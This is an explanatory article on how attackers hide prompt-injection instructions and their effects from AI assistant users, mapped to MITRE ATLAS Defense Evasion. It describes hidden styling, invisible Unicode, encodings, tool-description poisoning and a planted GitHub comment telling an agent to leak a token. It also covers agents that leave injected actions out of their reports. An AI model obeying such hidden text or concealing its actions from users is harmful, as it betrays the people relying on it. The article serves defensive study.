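# Defense Evasion Against AI Assistants: How Attackers Hide Malicious Instructions and Their Effects from the User

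## What the user of an AI assistant sees and does not see

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, which produces text by predicting how a given text continues. Many assistants also read a person's email, open files, search the web and act on accounts. Anyone who can put words into an email or a shared document can therefore try to direct the assistant that later reads it. Such an attack is more likely to succeed, and to keep succeeding, if the user notices neither the planted words nor their effects. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, classifies this kind of concealment under a tactic called Defense Evasion. Attackers exploit the fact that much of an assistant's work is hidden from the user even in normal use.

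### What the model reads

The model receives far more text than the user types. Its *context* is all the text it receives as input when it produces its next words: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the product), the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, documents the application fetched, results from other programs, and often notes from past sessions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) tells developers that the user's prompt "is only a small part of the context".

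OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. When the model needs a file or a web page, it writes a *tool call*, which is a message addressed to a program. The program runs, the application adds its output to the list as a tool message, and the model runs again on the longer list. This repeats until the model writes a message that hands control back to the user. An *agent* is a model that acts through tools in this way over several steps. The *trace* is the full record of the agent's run, including inputs, reasoning, tool calls and tool results, and the *final response* is the text it shows the user at the end. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) bases its account of such agents on this split, in which the final response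 reaches the user and everything before it stays internal.

According to OpenAI, users typically see their own messages, the assistant's replies and, in some cases, the messages to and from tools. They may not know that a system or developer message exists. Some models reason at length before answering, and OpenAI withholds that reasoning, though it may show a summary. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the application drops part of it, and the user may not know which part the model still has. In an application that a developer builds on OpenAI's models, the model cannot determine what the end user sees. These are ordinary design choices, and few people would want to read every message.

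### Why a model can take text for an order

The *Model Spec* grants no authority to tool messages or quoted text, so a model should treat a command inside a web page as information about the page, not as an instruction. The document describes intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can remove the cause of SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model, however, receives instructions and data together as one stream of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next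 token. David C concludes that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

Role labels are meant to tell a model where each part of its input stream came from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how strongly these labels affect what happens inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity alone. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then relabeled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still gave "user" a probability of 76–88% and never gave "tool" more than 20%. These models therefore represent text that sounds like a user in much the same way as text that comes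 from the user.

The confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts, an agent was asked to summarize a web page containing an order to upload a private file. The order stayed the same while the wording around it varied. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the classifier rated the order least user-like and in 70% where it rated the order most user-like. The four models were of moderate size, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. In a separate test, most models obeyed a standard fake user command in only 0–2% of cases, and the weakest in 26%. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, success rose to 56–70% on every model. A model that resists familiar wording may therefore still obey a command in unfamiliar wording.

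### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term *prompt injection* dates from 2022. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of someone telling a chatbot to disregard its instructions and reveal its hidden rules.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in content that the model will later read as data, such as a web page, an email or a document, without directly accessing the victim's assistant. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They also found that when Bing Chat's sidebar read the page a user had open, instructions on that page affected the model even if the user could not see them.

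Direct and indirect prompt injection differ in whom the attacker has to fool. With direct injection there is no separate user to deceive, so any concealment targets the company's filters and staff. With indirect injection the user is a third party, usually the victim, who might stop the run or report it. MITRE's *Indirect*, the ATLAS entry for this technique (AML.T0051.001), notes that the planted prompts "may be hidden or obfuscated from the user", though text in plain view can also work. Greshake and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which a website secretly adds instructions to text that a visitor copies and pastes into a chat.

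In all these cases, an outsider instructs the model to hide something from the user, through text that the model reads. A model can also hide a misaligned action from its user without being told to, as Scheurer and colleagues found in 2023 (cited by Lee and colleagues). The inputs then contain no planted instruction for a defender to find.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a manager asks her assistant to summarize a document that a supplier has shared with her. According to Microsoft, 365 Copilot usually takes her prompt, adds relevant content from the files, emails and chats she can access, sends the enlarged prompt to the model, and returns the response to her. The table shows these steps and one more that an agent with wider powers could take if the supplier's document contained a line addressed to AI assistants.

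| Step | What the model receives | What the manager sees |
|---|---|---|
| She types her request | Nothing yet | Her own sentence |
| The application assembles the context | The system prompt, saved notes and her sentence | Usually nothing |
| The application fetches the document | Its text, which may include passages that do not show on screen | Perhaps the file's name; the displayed page, if she opens it |
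| The model starts on the summary | Its own reasoning so far and any tool results | A progress line or a short list of actions |
| The model obeys the planted line and emails a budget file to the supplier | A tool result confirming that the email went out | A request for approval, if the product asks for one; otherwise perhaps one more line in the list |
| The model writes the final response | Everything above | The summary, with or without a mention of the email |

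The harmless run and the hijacked one look the same to her up to the fifth step. Access controls do not help much. Copilot reads only what the signed-in user may read, as Microsoft stresses, but the supplier legitimately shared this document with her. Her permissions determine which files enter the context but do not affect whether Copilot treats a sentence inside one of them as a command.

### Three observers

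An attacker may want to hide from the user, an automated filter, or an investigator who reads the logs later, and each of these checks different material.

Many products let the user open a history of the agent's actions, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a report on a public hacking competition, argues that these histories are too long and complex to inspect effectively in practice. Studies of ordinary errors, with no attacker involved, support this to some extent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used an agent that displayed its plan, each action and regular screenshots. Person and agent together got a pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of recipes in five of ten, and a comparison of aquarium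 ticket prices in ten of twelve. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and accepted a log entry listing three items in the cart, although the browser showed two. A redesigned display later helped another twelve people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, and those who missed an error felt more confident than before.

Users can miss what an AI assistant does partly because the evidence is scattered. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the facts behind an agent's choice lie across messages, tool results and intermediate files. In one of its examples, the code that scores an evaluation switches from exact matching to similarity of meaning, which changes what the score measures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a second problem, "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly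 approve an agent's steps stop looking closely at what they approve. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports, from a first study with twelve participants, that oversight often slipped without the user being aware of it. These small studies cover honest mistakes, so they cannot settle whether an attacker's action would be harder to spot because it was designed to go unnoticed, or easier because it does not belong in the task.

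The automated filter checks text at the model's input, its output or both. Microsoft, for instance, runs security, compliance and privacy reviews on Copilot's output before the user sees it. A filter that reads a document's extracted text ignores the page's layout, so it can still read words that are invisible to a person, and attackers need other ways to get past it. Greshake and colleagues list encoding the instructions as one way. Simple rephrasing can also be enough. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

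An investigator who examines an attack afterward has time and search tools that the user lacked, but how much she can reconstruct depends on which records the operator kept. If the logs hold only prompts and final responses, she knows no more than the user did. David C advises operators to consider logging the model's full input and output along with its tool use, and adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may expose it early. Even a good log of one session can be insufficient if the malicious instruction was stored in the assistant's memory during an earlier session.

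An attack hidden from one of these observers may be visible to another. Invisible text is hidden from the user, but a filter can still read it. An encoded passage that gets past a phrase filter may look odd to a person who finds it in a log.

### Hidden instructions and hidden effects

An attacker who only needs to deceive the user still has two things to hide, the instruction and its effect. An instruction is visible if the user could read it by opening the material in the normal way. An effect is visible if the assistant's final response reveals it or the user would ordinarily notice it. The table uses the supplier's document discussed earlier and one case from the competition.

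| | Effect visible | Effect hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction visible** | A readable comment in the document asks AI assistants to email the supplier the budget. The final response reports the email. | A marketing email carries the order in readable text. The agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. |
| **Instruction hidden** | Text that does not show on screen asks for the same email. The final response reports it. | The same invisible text asks for the same email. The final response contains only the summary. |

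A user who cannot see a malicious instruction may still learn of its effect. How the document displays its text determines whether the manager can read the instruction, before the model has done anything. She can learn of the effect later, from what the agent writes or from what its action changes in the world. The model may report the action like any other, even if the instruction behind it was invisible on the page. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with two runs of a banking agent that contain identical tool calls. One final response mentions the injected action, while the other, which they call a covert success, covers only the user's request. Some effects are noticeable whatever the final response contains. Ye and colleagues mention earlier research in which an email invitation let attackers turn on a boiler, which a person at home may well notice.

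In the deadline case, Dziemian and colleagues scored an attack by the agent's action and its final response. The score did not depend on whether a person could have read the planted text in the marketing email.

A defender who scans for invisible text will find nothing in the cases in the top row of the table, and one who searches final responses for unexpected actions will find nothing in those in the right-hand column. The trace is a better place to look, since in all four cells it contains a tool call that the user never asked for. But checking for such calls will miss an attacker who only wants the summary slanted in the supplier's favor, because that requires no extra tool call.

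## How MITRE ATLAS classifies defense evasion

MITRE organizes ATLAS by what an attacker is trying to achieve, so the catalogue has no separate categories for hidden instructions and hidden effects. Its Defense Evasion tactic includes examples of both, along with attacks that have little to do with AI assistants. To use it, defenders have to know what an entry means and which entries concern the user.

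### How the catalogue is built

A *tactic* is the attacker's purpose at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. A *technique* is a way of achieving a tactic, and a *sub-technique* is a narrower version of a technique. A sub-technique's identifier is its technique's identifier followed by a numbered suffix. For example, LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation, in which an attacker makes parts of a language model's answer look trustworthy, is AML.T0067, and its only sub-technique, Citations, is AML.T0067.000. ATLAS also contains *mitigations*, which are measures against particular techniques, and *case studies*, which describe an incident or a security exercise as a series of techniques.

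Version 2026.07 of the data file for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contains sixteen tactics, about 100 techniques and more than 70 sub-techniques. A separate list of relationships links these entries. In that list, a technique "achieves" a tactic, a sub-technique "specializes" a technique and a mitigation "mitigates" a technique. A technique can achieve several tactics. Readers need this list to identify the Defense Evasion techniques, because the descriptions don't name tactics and several that mention concealment belong to techniques with other tactics.

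MITRE created the catalogue in October 2020 and dates its oldest techniques to May 2021. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists updates in eighteen months between June 2021 and October 2025. The September 2025 release contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. It introduced a batch of agent-attack techniques that MITRE had developed with the security company Zenity. Releases have since become more frequent, and Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced a monthly schedule in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. They credit Secure AI, a MITRE project with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. With monthly releases, a list taken from version 2026.07 may soon be incomplete.

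The September 2025 release also gave techniques a maturity label, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. *Feasible* means the technique has worked in research. *Demonstrated* means it has worked on a realistic system, in a demonstration or a red team exercise, where a friendly team attacks a system to test it. *Realized* means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

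Each label means only that something has happened at least once, so one incident is enough for Realized. The labels don't show how often an attack succeeds or how common it is. Each label also applies to a whole technique, even when the description covers very different acts. Cunningham and Dotter present a new filter for these labels as a way to help prioritize between emerging and mature threats. The filter is less reliable for concealment, because an attack that nobody notices produces no incident report. A technique that hides things well may therefore stay at Demonstrated after attackers have started using it.

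### A narrow definition and a broad list

MITRE defines Defense Evasion (AML.TA0007) as the attacker's attempt "to avoid being detected by AI-enabled security software", giving malware detectors as the example. Under this definition, the AI is supposed to detect the attacker, but in an attack on an assistant, the attacker takes over the AI, and detection may depend on a person, such as a manager reading a summary.

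One sentence of the definition is broader and mentions avoiding detection throughout a compromise, without specifying by whom or what. MITRE classifies techniques in this broader sense. Its description of LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation includes evading users who interact with the model, and its description of LLM Prompt Obfuscation, which covers ways of hiding planted instructions, lists humans first among the observers to evade.

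The mismatch exists partly because the tactic's entry dates from January 2022, while MITRE added most of the techniques now under it in March 2025 or later. But MITRE last edited the entry in April 2025, four weeks after adding the first of those newer techniques, and left the narrow wording in place.

The relationship list links fifteen techniques and one sub-technique to the tactic. MITRE has no data field for the observer, so the grouping in this table is based on the wording of each description.

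| Observer evaded | Technique | Identifier | Added | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation | AML.T0067 | March 2025 | Demonstrated |
| The user | Citations (sub-technique) | AML.T0067.000 | March 2025 | Demonstrated |
| The user | Manipulate User LLM Chat History | AML.T0092 | October 2025 | Demonstrated |
| The person who receives a message | Impersonation | AML.T0073 | April 2025 | Realized |
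| People and automated filters | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | AML.T0068 | March 2025 | Demonstrated |
| People and security tools | Masquerading | AML.T0074 | April 2025 | Realized |
| The user's approval and other controls on an agent | Modify AI Agent Configuration | AML.T0081 | September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Whoever vets a component before adopting it | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | AML.T0109 | March 2026 | Realized |
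| Controls inside the AI system | Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | AML.T0094 | November 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Tools that monitor stored data | False RAG Entry Injection | AML.T0071 | March 2025 | Demonstrated |
| An AI model that does the detecting | Evade AI Model | AML.T0015 | May 2021 | Realized |
| A scanner of model files | Corrupt AI Model | AML.T0076 | April 2025 | Realized |
| An isolated environment for studying malware | Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion | AML.T0097 | November 2025 | Realized |
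| Security software in general | Exploitation for Defense Evasion | AML.T0107 | January 2026 | Demonstrated |

The tactic also includes LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), which does not fit a table of observers because its purpose is to make a model drop its restrictions. The last technique on the list, AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (AML.T0111), sets up a rug pull, in which an attacker publishes a harmless component, waits until people have adopted it and then releases a malicious update. The update gets less scrutiny because people usually examine a component most closely before they first install it.

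False RAG Entry Injection exploits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application searches a store of documents and adds the best matches to the model's context. The attacker writes a passage that the model will take for a separate search result, possibly with a false title, author and date, and puts it inside an ordinary document. Monitoring tools miss the false document, and an administrator cannot delete it directly.

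Of the fourteen entries in the table, only Evade AI Model fully fits the part of the definition about AI-enabled security software. LLM Prompt Obfuscation partly fits, because some of the filters it evades are language models. The scanner in Corrupt AI Model checks AI files, but the description does not require it to use AI.

The maturity labels follow a similar division. The six Realized entries describe the evasion of predictive models, the distribution of AI components, or older computer attacks that MITRE carried over from its network catalogue. Every entry that works through an assistant's prompt, answer or chat history is labeled Demonstrated. However, an entry under another tactic, Persistence, shows that concealment from assistant users has also occurred outside exercises and demonstrations.

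### Three entries at the edge of the subject

Evade AI Model is the technique that best matches the definition, but it has the least to do with the user. MITRE tags it for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, and mentions malware detection, network scanning and biometric login. It could arguably cover evading a filter that sorts incoming emails into safe and malicious before an assistant reads them, but not deceiving the person who reads the assistant's summary.

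Prompt injection and evasion of AI-enabled security software can be the same act when the security software is itself a language model. Under Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion, MITRE cites Check Point Research's report *New Malware Embeds Prompt Injection to Evade AI Detection*, which describes an attacker trying to avoid detection by giving the model instructions.

Masquerading covers misleading names, locations and file types. It usually hides what a component is before anyone starts a session with an assistant. In one case MITRE includes, an attacker takes over the name of a deleted or renamed project in a public registry such as Hugging Face, and systems that still use the old address fetch the attacker's file without anyone having to look at it. If that file is a model or a tool for an agent, the user starts with a compromised assistant and may have no suspicious document to find.

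Corrupt AI Model involves the developer who loads a model, not the assistant's user. The attacker damages a malicious model file so that a program cannot finish loading it. A scanner then fails to analyze the file, but the malicious code may run before the loading fails. The developer may well see an error message. By contrast, software can read invisible text in a document, but the user cannot see it.

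Not all sixteen entries that ATLAS lists under Defense Evasion describe ways to keep an assistant's user from noticing an instruction or its effect. Corrupt AI Model does not, Evade AI Model barely does, and Masquerading does only when the disguised component is part of the assistant. The count therefore overstates how much ATLAS contains about hiding things from users.

### Concealment under other tactics

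The same count also leaves out several techniques in the MITRE file that involve concealment from the user or a human reviewer but serve other tactics. Those tactics are Execution (running the attacker's code or instructions), Exfiltration (getting data out), Persistence (keeping a foothold), and Command and Control (sending orders to a system the attacker has already compromised).

| Technique | What stays hidden | Tactic |
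|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | The planted prompt, in some cases | Execution |
| LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | Private data inside the displayed answer | Exfiltration |
| AI Agent (AML.T0108) | The agent's actions, if the attacker orders it not to report them | Command and Control |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions (AML.T0110.000) | Orders in a tool's description that the model reads in full and a human reviewer sees only in part | Persistence |
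| AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Implementation (AML.T0110.001) | What a tool does besides its job | Persistence |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003) | Instructions in the template that comes packaged with a model file | AI Attack Staging, Persistence |

MITRE illustrates the poisoned implementation with an email tool that sends the message the user asked for but secretly blind-copies the attacker. The model does not have to read or obey a malicious instruction. If it reports that it sent the email, the report is accurate based on the information available to it. The trace may contain only the tool call the user requested, so a search for unrequested calls would find nothing. A defender would have to examine the tool's code or the message the tool actually sent.

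MITRE rates this sub-technique Realized and cites a report by the security company Koi on a backdoored email tool that stole messages. The report describes what is missing from Defense Evasion, a real incident in which an attacker got an agent's tool to do something its user had not asked for and would not ordinarily see.

ATLAS covers even less well the covert success that Lee and colleagues describe, in which the agent does not tell the user about the attacker's task. MITRE mentions an order not to report actions to the user in one sentence of AI Agent, a Command and Control entry. No Defense Evasion technique is about this omission. The closest is LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation, which describes changing parts of an answer to gain trust, but an agent can leave an email out of an accurate summary without making any such change. One analyst might stretch that entry to cover the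 case while another records no evasion, and their figures would then not be comparable.

The current filing is defensible because the purpose of LLM Response Rendering is to get data out, and invisibility is part of how it works. If MITRE linked every technique that benefits from going unnoticed to Defense Evasion, the tactic would cover much of the catalogue and stop being a useful category. MITRE could avoid this by adding a separate field that names the observer each technique evades. Each technique would stay under its main purpose, and defenders could still search for everything that conceals something from the user.

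### One act with two purposes

A technique can serve more than one tactic, because a technique is an act and a tactic is the purpose behind it. MITRE lists three of the sixteen Defense Evasion entries under other tactics too. One is Evade AI Model, which also falls under Initial Access and Impact. For instance, a deepfake that fools a biometric login both evades a check and gets the attacker in. Another is LLM Jailbreak, which also falls under Privilege Escalation, the tactic of gaining additional permissions.

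ATLAS lists the technique Modify AI Agent Configuration under both Persistence and Defense Evasion. An attacker who edits an agent's configuration file changes every agent that shares the file, and the change outlasts any single agent. The edit can also turn off the setting that makes the agent ask for approval before a harmful action. An investigator who treats the edit only as Persistence would restore the file but might not check what the agent did while the approval setting was off.

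An analyst who records only one purpose may miss part of an attack. Consider the version of the earlier example in which the supplier's document hides both the instruction and the emailed budget. The email is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086). If the analyst records only that, she will trace the file and block the address, but she has less reason to search other shared documents for invisible text or check earlier summaries for omitted actions. If she records only Defense Evasion, she may remove the hidden text and overlook that the budget has left the company.

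The choice also affects statistics. An organization that assigns one tactic to each incident will tend to choose the theft, because the theft did the damage, and its figures will then leave out concealment. Recording every tactic solves this, though the organization then has to count incidents separately, because the tactic totals will add up to more than the number of incidents.

A reader who checks only the Defense Evasion entries can also miss advice for defenders. One mitigation, AML.M0035, is for an organization to run controlled attacks against its own system. MITRE links it to four of the sixteen Defense Evasion entries: Evade AI Model, LLM Jailbreak, LLM Prompt Obfuscation and Modify AI Agent Configuration. For prompt obfuscation, it recommends tests with encoded, visually hidden and multilingual instructions. MITRE does not link it to Delay Execution of LLM Instructions. A test that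 closely fits that technique, planting instructions that a later user action or system event triggers, appears instead under a sub-technique of prompt injection that MITRE assigns to Execution.

### ATT&CK has divided the tactic

ATLAS took Defense Evasion from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks, and AML.TA0007 still refers to the ATT&CK tactic TA0005. MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the notes for ATT&CK version 19, announced on April 28 that the part of the catalogue for company networks now divides Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), Stealth covers attacks that security tools fail to recognize, though they are still running, because the attacker blends in with normal activity. Defense Impairment covers attacks that disrupt the tools themselves,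 for example by switching them off or altering logs.

Stealth kept the old identifier, TA0005, and Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*. The company, which sells security software, warns that existing detection rules for TA0005 will still match but cover a narrower set of behaviors. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains to its customers how to find and reassign affected rules.

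Version 2026.07 of ATLAS still has a single tactic named Defense Evasion, which refers to an ATT&CK tactic that now has a different name and a smaller scope. MITRE shows no sign of reversing the ATT&CK change. Its *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026) uses the label "stealth" in its data, and the version 20 notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), dated October 13, keep the same number of tactics for company networks and mention no reversal.

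The division matters to defenders because the two kinds of attack leave different evidence. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), an ATT&CK entry about attacks on security software, recommends looking for stopped processes, changed settings and a sudden end to the logs, and regularly checking that every machine expected to report is still doing so. None of these measures would reveal an attacker who hides instructions in a document without tampering with the tools.

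The division would put ATLAS's LLM Prompt Obfuscation under Stealth. Modify AI Agent Configuration would fall under both Stealth and Defense Impairment, since an attacker can use it to embed covert instructions or to disable the approval step. Edited chat history is harder to place. Positive Technologies counts altered or deleted logs as Defense Impairment, but a chat history is primarily for the user to read, and MITRE says attackers edit it to cover their tracks. The split would help a defender choose between searching for disguised content and searching for missing records. It would not settle how to classify hiding things from the user, because both definitions are about security tools and mechanisms.

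ATT&CK and ATLAS now overlap more in their coverage of hidden text. Version 19 of ATT&CK added a technique in which attackers use invisible Unicode characters to conceal malicious content, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*. That content is typically code for a program to reconstruct and run, whereas in ATLAS's LLM Prompt Obfuscation technique it is an instruction for a model to read.

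### OpenClaw's use of the tactic

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that users can extend with *skills*, packages of instructions and code from a registry named ClawHub. The project has published a threat model, a structured list of possible attacks and defenses. One page of it, *Defense evasion (AML.TA0007)*, applies the ATLAS tactic to two threats.

In the first threat, an attacker tries to get a malicious skill past ClawHub's moderation with methods such as lookalike letters with different character codes, encoded text, and code that loads only when the skill runs. ClawHub checks skills with fixed pattern rules, code scanning, a review by a language model, and VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs. OpenClaw still rates the remaining risk as medium because new disguises can get past all of these checks.

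The second threat concerns content that the agent fetches from outside. OpenClaw places this content between markers and adds a security notice, so that the model can tell where untrusted text begins and ends. An attacker may imitate the closing marker, and the model could then mistake the text that follows for trusted input. OpenClaw makes the markers hard to forge by including a random element, and it also checks for imitations. It again rates the remaining risk as medium and recommends checking the agent's output as well as its input. Here the attacker deceives the model, much as in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, where models treated text that sounded like a user as if a user had written it.

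OpenClaw assigns both threats to the technique Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043), which ATLAS links only to AI Attack Staging, the tactic for preparing an attack, and not to Defense Evasion. The choice is understandable, since the attacker has to craft the text first, but a program that matches OpenClaw's threats to ATLAS by technique would count them as preparation. LLM Prompt Obfuscation would suit the first threat better, because its description includes encoded instructions that get past filters. The second has no close equivalent under Defense Evasion, though ATLAS has a sub-technique under Discovery for finding out which markers a model uses (AML.T0069.000).

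MITRE's own file contains similar slips. Its entry on stolen web session cookies refers to a technique for stealing them as AML.T0103, but that identifier belongs to Deploy AI Agent. Exploitation for Credential Access and Exploitation for Defense Evasion both point to ATT&CK technique T1211. Anyone who combines these catalogues automatically should compare names as well as identifiers.

Both of OpenClaw's threats involve getting past a technical safeguard, which is close to how MITRE words the tactic. The page does not list the user among the affected components. A team that used the page as its checklist for Defense Evasion would test its scanners and markers, but not whether an agent emails a file and then leaves the email out of its answer.

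## Hiding instructions in what the model reads

One program usually draws a document on the screen for a person, and another extracts its text for the model. The two programs follow different rules about what to include, so the model can receive words the person never sees. In ATLAS, exploiting this difference is part of LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068), which also covers disguises meant for automated filters. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden prompts in PDF files, finds the same mechanism in web pages, comments and fonts.

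In July 2026, someone filed a bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss problems with it. The page shows a description of a crash caused by special characters in an access key, but the report's source text also contains a comment that GitHub doesn't display. The comment is addressed to the AI agent that checks the project's bug reports for duplicates. It claims that the agent is in a maintenance mode and tells it to copy the project's access token to a place where a later step might publish it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) includes this report in its survey of GitHub. The survey recorded what attackers had planted but not whether the projects' agents obeyed.

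### Styling and hidden page elements

A web page's styling can make the text a person sees differ from the text a model reads. An attacker can put an instruction in the page and style it so that the browser draws it in the background color, at a tiny size, outside the visible area, behind an image or not at all. The person sees blank space or a picture. A program that extracts the text without applying the styling passes the instruction to the model with the rest of the text.

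PDF files allow similar tricks. *PhantomLint* (2025), which proposes a detector for hidden prompts in PDFs and web pages, describes text that a PDF viewer does not display but a reader can still select with the mouse. *CrackedPDFs* mentions a version that uses a manipulated font to make the letters on the screen differ from the characters stored in the file. The person sees no suspicious blank area, only a normal sentence, while the model receives a different one.

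Browsers do not display HTML comments, so instructions in them need no styling to stay hidden. Browsers also do not display HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a web server sends before the page.

These methods fail when the extraction program leaves out the same material as the display. An instruction in a comment has no effect if the application removes comments, and an instruction in a header has none if the application reads only the page. According to *PhantomLint*, a common extraction tool also misses text placed outside a PDF's page area, so an application that relies on that tool would not pass the text to the model. The methods can also fail because the person sees the text. GitHub ignores styling in a project's description, so text hidden with styling is readable there, though it stays hidden on other sites that republish the description and apply the styling.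 White text may become visible when the reader switches to a dark background.

### Characters with no visible shape

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters. Some join or separate neighboring letters, while others set the direction of the text or choose between versions of a symbol. An attacker can write an instruction entirely in such characters. A reader can't see the instruction, and if she copies the text around it, she copies the instruction too.

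*Tag characters* are the best-known example. Each corresponds to an ordinary English letter, digit or punctuation mark. According to Cisco, they were meant for attaching invisible labels to text, and their only legitimate use now is to form certain flag emojis, such as England's. On January 11, 2024, the security researcher Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT could follow an instruction written in them. Cisco says this works because the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks each tag character into parts from which the model can recover the ordinary letter.

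Zero-width characters, which take up no space on the line, can also carry a message in binary code. No single character stands for a letter, so the model has to work out the code before it can read the message. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests both methods on five frontier models, giving them graded hints. It also describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger earlier used tag characters to get hidden prompts into Microsoft Copilot and extract data through hidden links.

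A character that is invisible in one program may be visible in another. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), researchers displayed 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. They kept the 130 that had no visible effect, but warned that some might still appear as symbols or extra spacing in certain browsers or editors. The method also fails if the application removes the characters or the model cannot decode them.

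### Images and file metadata

MITRE describes how attackers can hide instructions in the content of images, audio and office documents, or in their *metadata*. Metadata is information stored alongside the content, such as a photo's camera settings or a document's properties.

An attacker can hide an instruction in an image as a pattern of pixels too faint for a person to notice. The instruction can also be ordinary writing in a screenshot or an image of an invoice, which the application converts to text with optical character recognition (OCR). MITRE includes this second method in a separate technique for getting prompts into a victim's system (AML.T0093). A person who opens the image can read the writing, which may be small, but a filter that checks only typed text will miss it. Shrinking or compressing the image may destroy a faint pattern, and written instructions can fail if the OCR program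 misreads them.

Attackers can hide instructions in the metadata of a photo or document. The file looks normal to the person because most viewers show metadata only on request. The model receives the instructions only if the application passes the metadata along, so an application that sends only the picture or the document's body blocks this method without any special defense.

### Encodings that nobody reads as instructions

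Attackers can hide an instruction in visible text by encoding it. Base64 turns data into a string of letters and digits, and rot13 replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet. A person skips what looks like technical code, while a model may be able to decode and read the instruction.

Nakibly and Babo found attackers combining encoding with other methods. One project's README, the introductory file that GitHub displays on a project's front page, contained a comment with a string of hexadecimal digits. Decoded, the string was an instruction for language models to buy a particular digital token. The comment hid the string from people, and the encoding made the instruction harder for a filter to recognize. Another attacker sent one project the same request twice, disguising its characters the second time to get past filters.

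Encoding an instruction is less reliable than hiding it with styling, which delivers ordinary sentences to the model. Encoding fails when the model does not decode the string, or decodes it but treats the result as data rather than as an instruction.

### Tool descriptions and rules files

An agent also reads text that comes with its own software, including the definitions that explain what each tool does and how to call it. A definition may include a description, parameter names, examples and help text, while the user may see only a name and a short summary. An attacker can therefore hide instructions from a human reviewer in the parts of the definition that aren't shown, as MITRE describes in entry AML.T0110.000.

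The attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. Applications often put the definitions of all connected tools into the model's context, so an instruction in one tool's definition can change how the agent uses another tool. MITRE calls this *tool shadowing*. Suppose the manager from the earlier example connects a calendar tool whose definition contains an instruction about sending email. Her assistant might then misuse the trusted email tool without calling the calendar tool. An investigator who looked only at the tool calls would see a strange email but nothing linking it to the calendar tool. To find the link, the investigator would need a record of the tool definitions the model received.

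Rules files create a similar problem for programmers. SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* explains that these files guide a coding assistant, for example by telling it to follow certain practices or answer in a certain language. In March 2025, Paganini's *Rules File Backdoor* reported that the company Pillar Security had used hidden Unicode characters in such files to make GitHub Copilot and Cursor insert malicious code. ATLAS includes the research as case study AML.CS0041, and PromptRiskDB's *Rules File Backdoor* classifies it as a nine-step exercise, meaning researchers carried it out, not criminals.

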